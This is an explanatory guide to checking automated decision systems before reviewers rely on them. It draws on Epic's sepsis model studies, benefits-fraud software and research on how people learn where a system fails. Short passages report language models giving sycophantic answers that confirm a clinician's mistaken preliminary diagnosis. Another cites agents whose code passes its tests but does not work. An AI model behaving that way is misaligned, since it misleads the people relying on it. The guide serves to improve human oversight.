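Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2021). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly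 chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so scoring patients at random would give 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

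One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which his team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Results for this first version have varied widely since. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83, and a review of Epic's tools by Northwell Health researchers found 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

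Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The researchers then set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. The AUROC of 0.63 is therefore out of date for the current model, but most of its alerts were still false.

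The differences between sites matter more to a reviewer. Sepsis was more than twice as common at the University of Michigan (4.1 per cent of visits) as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8 per cent). Yet 13 per cent of Michigan's flags were right, against 20 per cent of MetroHealth's, although the arithmetic of the table would predict the reverse. The reason is that specificity was 83 per cent at Michigan and 96 per cent at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity and adjusted only for how common sepsis was, it would have expected nearly 40 per cent of its flags to be right.

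### What differs between settings

The mix of patients affects even AUROC, which does not depend directly on how common the condition is. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were probably easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. A ward doctor who relied on the 0.89 would trust the model too much. An earlier study of the first version found worse results in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability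 to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Organisations also record data differently. The second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan but under 10 per cent at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. At Mass General Brigham, when an oxygen entry was missing, the software treated the patient as breathing ordinary air. On a ward where nurses often forgot that entry, some patients would look healthier than they were.

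Local practice can make a system seem better than it is. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47 once researchers counted only scores from before treatment. The second version's AUROC for the definition it was trained on did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis.

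Performance can also drift, as when a lender builds its model in years of low unemployment and then uses it in a recession. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift, but their test ran only from mid-March to the end of August, so it missed most of the winter.

The same output can be reliable enough for one use but not for another. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who developed it at some point during the stay. Predictions over the whole stay might suit a watchlist, but they would be a weak basis for giving a patient antibiotics immediately.

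### How to run a local validation

The deployer should first write down what the output will be used for, which outcome counts as positive, and what score will trigger a flag. The deployer can then proceed in five steps.

1. Choose a representative sample. The simplest is every case over a period long enough to include busy and quiet months. It must include cases that the system did not flag, and must not overlap with the cases used to train it.
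2. Run the system silently. The software stores its output, but nobody who handles the cases sees it. Mass General Brigham did this before deciding whether to use the sepsis model.
3. Obtain outcomes independently. Whoever decides what was true of each case should not know the score. Where a computer rule does this job, a person should check a random selection by hand.
4. Report results by subgroup, with an interval around each figure that shows how far chance alone might have moved it.
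5. Repeat the test after every update and at fixed intervals. The old and new versions can run side by side for a while, as they did at the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied. Between tests, a sudden change in the share of people flagged is a cheap warning.

The definition of the outcome can affect measured performance as much as the choice of system. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. A hospital should use the definition closest to the decision its reviewers make, even if another gives a better result.

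Performance in a subgroup is hard to measure because the precision of a sensitivity figure depends on how many people in the group have the condition. If the system catches 320 of 400 such people, its sensitivity is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 76 to 84. If it catches 8 of 10, the estimate is the same but the interval runs from about 49 to 94, so the system may be excellent for that group or may miss half of its cases. Where 2 per cent of people have the condition, a deployer needs about 500 members of a group to find 10 cases, and 20,000 to find 400.

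Even a narrow interval can mislead when there are few positive cases. Dutta and colleagues had only one sepsis case among 1,397 obstetric admissions, but reported an AUROC of 0.80 with an interval of 0.78 to 0.81. They calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling their own data, and resampling one patient cannot show how much such patients differ. A report should therefore print the number of positive cases beside every subgroup figure. If there are only a few, the deployer can pool data from several years or several similar sites. If that is impossible, the deployer should record the group's performance as unknown.

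### How many organisations test

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (ONC, 2025), a brief from the federal office for health information technology, covers a 2024 national survey of American hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 82 per cent had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 74 per cent had done so for bias. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models, with 71 per cent doing so for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias. Among members of hospital groups, 76 per cent had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 per cent of independent hospitals.

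These answers probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, usually through a senior IT manager, and they could answer yes if a test had been done anywhere in their health system. Another 15 per cent did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported a figure of 61 per cent from a study of the 2023 survey. ONC's own 2023 figure for testing at least some models was already 80 per cent, so the gap between 61 and 82 per cent is not evidence of progress.

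TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes a smaller, more recent set of interviews with 27 American health care leaders, held in May and June 2026. Among organisations that had deployed AI tools from outside suppliers, 92 per cent had evaluated them, but only 44 per cent of the leaders had a dedicated environment for testing. For some leaders, validation meant checking that a tool fitted the workflow. A hospital could evaluate a tool thoroughly in this sense and still not know how many of its flags are correct.

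Michigan's unemployment agency learned too late how often its automated fraud findings were wrong. From 2013 to 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to find that people claiming benefits had committed fraud. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, did not involve fraud. This figure is the share of fraud findings that were wrong and does not measure how much fraud the system missed, though people often quote it as the system's error rate. A small test would have been enough to reveal the problem. If staff had checked 100 random findings in the first month and found 93 of them wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have run from about 86 to 97 per cent.

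### When the outcome is known only for some people

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends to him. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, accepts 600 and sees 60 of those borrowers default. It knows that 10 per cent of its acceptances were wrong, but not how many of the 400 applicants it refused would have defaulted. If it had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. Retraining the system on the bank's own records will not fill this gap, because they lack the same outcomes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

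The most reliable remedy is to accept a small random sample of the people whom the system would refuse. If the bank lends to 40 of the 400 and 28 repay, it can estimate that about 70 per cent of refused applicants would have repaid, with an interval of roughly 55 to 82 per cent. The 12 defaults cost the bank money, but it can limit the loss by making the loans small. Random acceptance is not an option where wrongly accepting someone could lead to a death. Fraud investigators have the reverse problem, since they learn the truth only about people they investigate. Adding random cases to their list, as the Dutch guide suggests, would supply the missing outcomes.

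Other methods cost less but rest on stronger assumptions. The bank can ask a credit agency whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those who found another lender may be the safer ones. If it assigns files to officers at random, it can compare lenient officers with strict ones, because the lenient officers' borrowers include people the strict ones would have refused. It can also have experienced staff reassess a sample of refusals without seeing the score, but their opinions don't show whether the applicants would have repaid, and they may share the system's biases.

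Hospitals have a less obvious version of the problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a correct alert counted as a false alarm if nobody recognised the patient's sepsis. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. The researchers point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. A silent test prevents alerts from influencing orders, but it does not reveal the cases that clinicians never recognised. Finding those requires someone to read a random sample of untreated patients' records.

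### What to put on the reviewer's page

The reviewer needs a one-page summary rather than the full validation report. The page needs to use counts instead of technical terms, because people easily confuse "the system flags 82 per cent of sepsis cases" with "82 per cent of flags are sepsis". The example below uses Mass General Brigham's results with the alert set at a score of 9.

| What the reviewer should know | Example |
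|---|---|
| What a flag is for | A prompt to examine the patient for sepsis; not a reason to start treatment by itself |
| What was tested, where and when | Version 2, trained on local patients; nine hospitals; March to August 2024 |
| Out of 100 flags, how many are right | 11 |
| Out of 100 people with the condition, how many the system flags | 82 |
| Out of 1,000 people not flagged, how many have the condition | About 7 |
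| What the score means | A higher score means a higher risk; 60 does not mean 60 per cent |
| Where the results differ | For patients admitted through the emergency department, an alert at 18 works better: about 20 of 100 flags are right, and it catches 69 of 100 cases |
| Where performance is unknown | Obstetric admissions (one case) |
| Date of the next test, and whom to ask | For the hospital to fill in |

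The deployer should attach any list of known errors and replace the page whenever the system changes, because an outdated page can do harm. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, so a nurse who changes hospitals may find that a product with the same name has a very different share of false alarms.

If the deployer can't fill in the page, it should hide the output from reviewers, let them decide from the file, and run the system silently until it has enough outcomes. The developer's figures for sensitivity and specificity, combined with a local estimate of how common the condition is, can help the deployer decide whether a test is worthwhile. But the comparison between Michigan and MetroHealth suggests that those developer figures are too unreliable to put on the page. If the deployer is already using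 the system and can't switch it off immediately, a person should fully assess every case before any adverse decision takes effect. That person should treat a flag as a reason to look at a case sooner rather than as evidence against the person in it.

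## Are the conditions in which the system fails known?

A local test may show that 20 of every 100 flags are wrong, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the flag in front of her is one of the 20. If the wrong flags are concentrated in cases she can recognise, she can check those closely and spend less time on the rest. A warning such as "results may be less accurate for some claimants" doesn't let her do this, because she can't tell which claimants are affected, how much less accurate the results are, or what she should do about it.

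### What a usable entry contains

Suppose a benefits office uses software that compares the income people declare with their employers' records and flags possible overpayments. Staff checked 1,000 recent flags against payslips and found 200 of them wrong. The office could give its reviewers a table like this one, headed with the software's version and the dates of the cases. All the figures are invented.

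| What the reviewer sees | Wrong flags | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two employers on the income page with the same tax number | 48 of 60 | Check whether they are one job under two names; if so, delete the duplicate and run the software again |
| One month's pay more than double the month before | 42 of 60 | Ask for the payslip; if it shows back pay, assign the money to the months in which the claimant earned it |
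| A "scanned form" icon beside the declared income | 30 of 80 | Compare the figure on the scan with the figure on the screen |
| None of the above | 80 of 800 | Review in the usual way |

The first column describes only things on the reviewer's screen. An analyst might discover that the software often goes wrong for people who change jobs a lot, but a reviewer can't use that finding if her screen shows only each person's current employer. The analyst then has to find a sign of the same problem that is visible on the screen or ask the developer to display the job history.

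The error rate for each condition matters because some conditions justify more doubt than others. Four in five flags are wrong when an employer appears twice. Only 30 of the 80 flags on scanned forms are wrong, so a reviewer who cleared all 80 would override 50 correct flags.

The reviewer's action in the last column is often to correct the input rather than reject the output. A nurse who knows that the sepsis software scores a patient as breathing ordinary air when the oxygen entry is missing can fill in the entry and wait for a new score. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes people doing something similar in a strategy game. The researchers had planted faults in the AI players, one of which stopped attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the fault used their own units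 to lure enemies out of that corner.

### Where the entries come from

The first place to look is the developer's documentation. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. This duty takes effect on the same postponed dates as the oversight duties. In Colorado, the developer's statement of known limitations must include circumstances in which the system should not be used, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

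The adopted wording may differ, but the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules would require a developer to describe limitations in a way that gives deployers "accurate expectations". The developer could withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and would have to name its legal authority for withholding them. It would still have to give the deployer a version that discloses enough without revealing the secret. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model would also have to pass on that firm's documentation.

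Neither the AI Act nor the Colorado draft requires an error rate for each circumstance. A deployer that reads "performance may be reduced with incomplete records" should ask which missing fields matter, how many such cases the developer tested, and how many the system got wrong. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing to answer, because these counts don't reveal how the software works.

The developer can't know that one benefits office still accepts handwritten forms, so the rest of the list has to come from local records. The validation results by subgroup help, particularly if the analyst also breaks them down by type of input. Some findings don't belong on a reviewer's list. If the software wrongly flags one ethnic group more often, telling reviewers to be more lenient with that group would mean treating people differently by ethnicity, which may be unlawful. The deployer should instead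 fix the software or have staff assess every flag in full.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, but too few people complain to estimate an error rate from these records. Past correct overrides show only the errors that reviewers already notice. To find the errors they miss, the office needs to recheck a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted.

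### From a log of errors to a short list

An analyst with a few thousand past cases can build the list in six steps.

1. Establish which recommendations were wrong by checking the facts, since an override may be mistaken. The log must also include recommendations that were right. If 70 per cent of wrong flags concern people with two jobs, that means nothing if 70 per cent of right flags do too.
2. Set the newest cases aside without looking at them.
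3. Read 50 or 100 of the older errors and write down, for each, what on the screen might have given it away. Group the notes into candidate conditions.
4. Count the right and wrong recommendations under each candidate, and drop those that are too rare or too weak.
5. Count again on the newest cases. Drop any candidate that no longer stands out, and print only the new figures in the table.
6. Write an action for each condition, then give two reviewers the same 30 files and see whether they agree about which ones fit.

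*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) offers two measures for the fourth step. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall under a condition. The error ratio is the number of wrong cases under the condition divided by the number of right ones. The duplicate employer condition in the table has a coverage of 48 out of 200, or 24 per cent, and an error ratio of 48 to 12, or 4. A condition like "complicated claims" might cover most of the errors but also so many correct flags that it would help the reviewer very little. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum ratio of 0.5, so at least one case in three is wrong, but they would accept a lower one where errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

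The fifth step guards against coincidence. If flags are wrong 20 per cent of the time under every condition, and an analyst tries out 100 conditions with ten cases each, about 12 of those conditions will show four or more errors by chance, which is at least twice the average rate. Most of those 12 will show ordinary error rates on fresh cases.

Software can help with the reading in the third step. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, questions that various models had answered wrongly and asked what the questions had in common. They scored its descriptions from 1 to 5 against patterns they already knew. The simplest version of this method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. A rival method that first clustered similar questions never scored above 3.25. In their view, a description scoring 3 often leaves out something important,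 so an analyst should treat such descriptions as candidates and still do the counting.

### How people learn a system's errors

Without a list of failure conditions, reviewers have to work them out from experience. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how well people form a mental model of the system's errors, meaning their own idea of when the system will be wrong.

Participants, hired online, played a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Participants could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was below one in five. Participants couldn't judge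 the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. They got feedback after every round.

For one participant, the automated system, Marvin, failed on all small circles and nothing else. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter. Participants scored higher when the errors followed one simple rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features.

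Irregular errors were even harder to learn. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule, but always right on those that didn't. Participants took longer to learn these rules, but they improved. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that didn't. Someone who knew the rule would have judged Marvin correctly 85 per cent of the time, yet participants stayed close to 50 per cent.

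Conditions in the game were more favorable than in most workplaces. An override always produced the right answer, and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants. Most importantly, people learned of each mistake immediately. A benefits reviewer may not learn for months, if ever, that she approved a wrong flag. If it takes 45 rounds of instant feedback to learn about small circles, it seems unreasonable to expect reviewers to discover the duplicate employers unaided. When two systems are equally accurate, the results also give a buyer a reason to prefer the one whose errors follow a simpler and more regular pattern.

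### When an update moves the errors

An update can make a system more accurate but the final decisions worse. Suppose the old version gets 200 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and 160 of those fall under conditions that reviewers know and always catch. If reviewers catch none of the others, 40 wrong decisions remain. The new version gets only 100 wrong, but all of them are in cases that the old version handled correctly. Reviewers don't expect errors there and catch only 20, so 80 wrong decisions remain. The system's accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, but the number of wrong decisions has doubled. That number will rise further if reviewers keep overriding the system under the old conditions, where it is now right.

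*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, an earlier paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, found that updating to a more accurate model can hurt joint performance if the new model's errors don't match what people have learned. It measures an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example above, that is 700 out of 800, or 87.5 per cent.

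A deployer can measure how a new version changes the system's failures before switching by running both versions on the same past cases. The cases that only the new version gets wrong are the ones to analyse first, because reviewers have learned to trust the system on them. Reviewers should get the revised list of known failure conditions on the day of the change, with obsolete entries removed.

In Colorado, developers will have to tell deployers about material updates and keep changelogs for at least three years, according to Davis Polk. A changelog records what the developer changed, but the deployer still has to find out in which of its own cases the system now fails.

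### What happens when people are told

Even a general warning helps somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 Spanish-speaking students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI system labelled each sample. It had a single failure condition, as it was wrong on every sample with 40 per cent dark cells and right on all the others.

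The researchers told one group that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 per cent were correct, and gave a third no figure. Of the samples where the system failed, the three groups misclassified 13, 20 and 29 per cent respectively. The clearest difference was between the first and third groups, but it was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted task. In a later experiment, people who had read a general warning still made more errors with the system than people who worked without it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a result from chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

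None of these people learned where the system would fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposed giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular kinds of case. It found, across three kinds of task, that these descriptions could improve the joint accuracy of user and system. They helped people notice failures and made them rely more on the system where it was accurate.

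Another group, led by Hussein Mozannar, had less success in 2023 with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Teaching people the failure patterns of GPT-3.5 did not make them more accurate at answering exam questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. So they asked 20 participants, before and after teaching, whether they would use the model for each question. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures, and the average improvement was large.

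The participants were doctoral students and their friends. They saw the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group that went without the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But on questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64 to 12 per cent, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. That is a good reason to try entries out on two reviewers first.

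Together, the two results suggest that the "what to do" column matters as much to a deployer as the others. A reviewer who recognises a doubtful recommendation but can't work out the right answer needs a document to request or a colleague to ask. But the evidence is still thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that little research has compared different patterns of error.

### Why language models are harder to list

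The overpayment software always gives the same output for the same figures, but a language model may give different advice about the same claimant if the caseworker asks "Is there any reason to refuse?" instead of "Does she qualify?" According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a clinician who mentions a preliminary diagnosis may steer the model towards a wrong answer, and the model's confident reply may then seem to confirm the clinician's mistake. Errors that depend on wording look random to anyone who sees only the claimant's file, like the errors in the version of the Marvin game that participants could hardly learn.

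Language models also explain their recommendations, but the explanations can be inconsistent and don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that users are often unaware of these problems. A reviewer therefore can't count on a weak argument to reveal a wrong recommendation. Fluent prose probably also makes people more inclined to accept wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

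Agents carry out a series of actions by themselves, so they can make errors in those actions as well as in their answers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use agents, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other research describing code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

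A deployer can still list many of the conditions in which the system fails. It can start by removing variation in how questions are worded. If the software sends every case to the model with the same fixed question, the analyst can measure errors for that question much as for any other system. Where staff write their own questions, they can recognise when a question suggests an answer and ask again neutrally. The radiology paper also proposes this, as an idea that still needs testing.

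The conditions in which a system fails can include the subject of the question. When Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill required, one skill accounted for 11 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, and five skills accounted for 38 per cent of GPT-3.5's. This shows that a language model's errors can cluster in ways that people can describe, although both models are long out of date and a list of their weak skills would be useless for a current model.

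Low confidence may be another sign that the system is likely to fail, if the deployer has checked that it goes with more errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model was wrong on 76 of the 122 test questions for which its confidence was low. The researchers gave these questions to people and showed some of them the model's top two answers. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. A reviewer with a low-confidence recommendation therefore needs evidence from outside the model more than she needs the model's second answer.

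For agents, the list may have to describe types of mistake rather than types of case. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) showed participants cards, each with the name of a failure, a definition and a short scenario. A deployer could use the same format and add how often each failure happens and what to do about it.

### Errors that are not on the list

A list of known failure conditions may make reviewers careless about everything it leaves out. A reviewer who checks for duplicate employers, back pay and scanned forms and finds none may well approve the flag without reading further. This is partly intended, because her time is limited and the list is supposed to direct it. Whether it is reasonable for her to stop there depends mostly on how completely the list covers the system's failures.

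Suppose reviewers catch 30 per cent of the benefits software's 200 wrong flags without a list, and that with one they catch 80 per cent of the errors it covers but only 10 per cent of the rest. Without a list, they catch 60 errors. The list in the table covers 120 errors, so reviewers using it catch 96 of those and 8 others, for a total of 104. If it covered only 30 errors, they would catch 24 of those and 17 others, which is fewer than they would catch without a list. At these detection rates, a list has to cover about 29 per cent of the errors before reviewers catch more with it than without it. It would need to cover more if the unlisted errors were more serious.

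That is why the table has a fourth row, which shows the reviewer that one in ten flags is wrong even when no listed condition applies. These errors make up 80 of the 200. The deployer can also fully check a random sample of cases where no listed condition applies, which will uncover new conditions. Neither measure helps much with cases unlike any the analyst has seen, because their error rate is unknown.

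Little direct evidence shows how large the effect is. Stringham and colleagues saw correct predictions rise from 0 to 63 per cent on a few questions that matched none of the patterns they had taught, so the teaching doesn't seem to have done harm there. But they asked only whether people would use the model, not how carefully they would check its answer. A deployer can test for the effect by giving the list to half its reviewers and planting both listed and unlisted kinds of error in everyone's queue. If the reviewers with the list catch fewer errors in total, the deployer should expand the list or withdraw it.

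## Is this case outside what the system was built for?

The benefits office's list can cover only the kinds of claim the office has seen often enough to count. Suppose the software flags a claim from a woman who works on a fishing boat and earns a share of each catch, but the developer built and tested it on people with monthly salaries. Flags on claims like hers may be wrong one time in ten or nine times in ten, and nobody has the figures to tell which. Her claim is out-of-domain, so the software's measured accuracy doesn't apply to it.

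The system's domain can grow as the office checks more kinds of cases. If the office checks 300 flags on people who are paid by the catch and counts the errors, it will know how far to trust later flags on such people, even if it finds that those flags deserve very little trust.

### Four kinds of out-of-domain case

The person may be unlike those in the training data. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool that marks broken bones on X-rays. The children had osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare genetic disease that makes bones fragile and, after repeated breaks, oddly shaped. The developer had not trained the tool specifically on such patients.

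An ordinary person may have a corrupt or incomplete record, for example because a clerk typed an extra zero into a salary or a scanner blurred half a page.

The world may have changed since the developer collected the data. If the government raises the amount that claimants may earn and the software still applies last year's limit, it will flag people who now owe nothing. Their files look normal, so a reviewer who reads only the file will probably miss the problem.

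Staff may also use the output to answer a question the system was not designed for. A hospital short of beds might use a sepsis score to choose who leaves intensive care. The patients and their data are the kind the system was built for, but a low risk of sepsis doesn't mean that someone can breathe without help.

Everybody is unusual in some respect, but most differences don't matter, so a reviewer should ask whether a difference could plausibly change the answer. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, looked for ways to create out-of-domain cases by leaving a group out of the training data. In a set of records on American defendants, splitting by gender changed the model's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, while leaving out everyone under 25 lowered its accuracy on that group by about 10 points.

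### Why the confidence score may stay high

Many systems print a confidence score, but the score can be high even for a strange case, because the system calculates it from the same learned pattern as the recommendation. Suppose a lender's model has learned that the odds of repayment are even at an income of 40,000 and double with every further 10,000. At 80,000 the odds are 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If a clerk types an extra zero and turns 40,000 into 400,000, the odds become about 69 billion to 1. The model's confidence is then higher than for any real applicant, even though it had no data at that income.

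Forcing a model to choose from a fixed list has a similar effect. One model that Liu and her co-authors built sorts biographies into five professions: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Given a dentist's biography, such a model still has to choose one of the five, and words like "practice" and "patients" may make the choice look easy.

*PolypSAM-Open*, a paper on software that outlines growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy, measured how well a standard model's output separated surgical instruments from real polyps. The AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than chance, because the model rated the instruments as more familiar than the polyps. It also drew neat outlines around the instruments, with no sign of uncertainty to alert the doctor.

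Checking calibration beforehand doesn't solve this, because the deployer can check it only on cases whose outcomes it knows. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the system's confidence helped them follow its recommendations when they were right and resist them when they were wrong. But relying on that confidence will mislead reviewers when an unusual case gets a high score.

### Checks a reviewer can make without statistics

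| Check | Where to look | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The developer's instructions, set against the decision at hand | The tool estimates the risk of sepsis, and the decision is about a discharge |
| Excluded groups | The instructions and the local test report | The applicant is 17, and the test covered adults |
| Missing or implausible inputs | The data the system used, beside the original documents | A blank field, or a salary ten times the one on the payslip |
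| Recent changes | A dated notice from the deployer | A new law, form or scanner since the last test |
| Facts the system never received | The rest of the file and the person's own account | A dentist's letter, or a flood that closed the workplace |

The deployer can prepare most of this. The reviewer's page already covers the intended use and the untested groups, so the deployer only needs to add the recent changes. But the deployer shouldn't just copy the developer's description. The maker of the fracture tool confirmed to Pauling and colleagues that the product was meant for adults and children, with no lower age limit. A reviewer who relied on that would have found nothing in it that excluded a child with brittle bones. The researchers learned only through private correspondence that 8.2 per cent of the training data came from children aged 12 or under.

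If the page doesn't show whether the system has been tested on people like the one under review, reviewers may assume it has. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers did not tell participants whether the system had been validated, and thought participants had probably assumed it was validated and free of errors.

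The last check in the table is the easiest to abuse. In the classic example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make such exceptions make too many. So the reviewer should be able to name the fact and explain how it bears on the outcome, not just say that "this family seems different."

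### Automatic warnings

Software can do some of this checking. The simplest aid is a range check, which compares each entry with fixed limits, such as an age between 16 and 110. It would catch the salary of 400,000 if the limit were 200,000, but it would miss a 19-year-old with 15 years of service because each number is possible by itself. The deployer therefore also needs rules that compare fields with each other.

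A distance score uses all the fields together to measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. The software turns each case into a list of numbers, puts them on a common scale, and then calculates, for example, the average distance to the ten nearest training cases. A reviewer can't interpret a distance of 4.2 by itself, so *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* proposes also giving clinicians the smallest, largest and middle range of distances in the training data. If half of the training cases lay between 0.8 and 1.5 and the farthest at 3.1, the reviewer could see that a case at 4.2 is farther out than any of them. Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide for images, so *PolypSAM-Open* measures distance within the model's internal representation.

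Another method compares several models trained on different samples of the same data. The models learn much the same pattern where data are plentiful, but they can disagree elsewhere. Five models might put a salaried worker's chance of an overpayment at 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 per cent, and the fisherwoman's at 15, 33, 48, 77 and 90. The reviewer needs to see the spread, because the average would hide it. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, software that checked whether a bottle held the right pills made each prediction 50 times and showed pharmacists a chart of the results.

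Measuring a case's distance from the training data, or the disagreement between models, can miss some problems. If five lending models have all learned that repayment rises with income, they will agree about an applicant whose income was entered with an extra zero. Neither measure will reveal a change in the law or a misuse of the output, because the inputs look the same as before. The reviewer and the deployer have to catch those two problems.

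*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* sets a useful standard for buyers, which is that when the data shift, a model should either be unaffected or report more uncertainty as the shift grows. A deployer can test this by taking 200 old cases with known outcomes and blurring scans or deleting fields in stages. If accuracy falls and the model doesn't report more uncertainty, its warnings are of little use.

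### Conformal prediction

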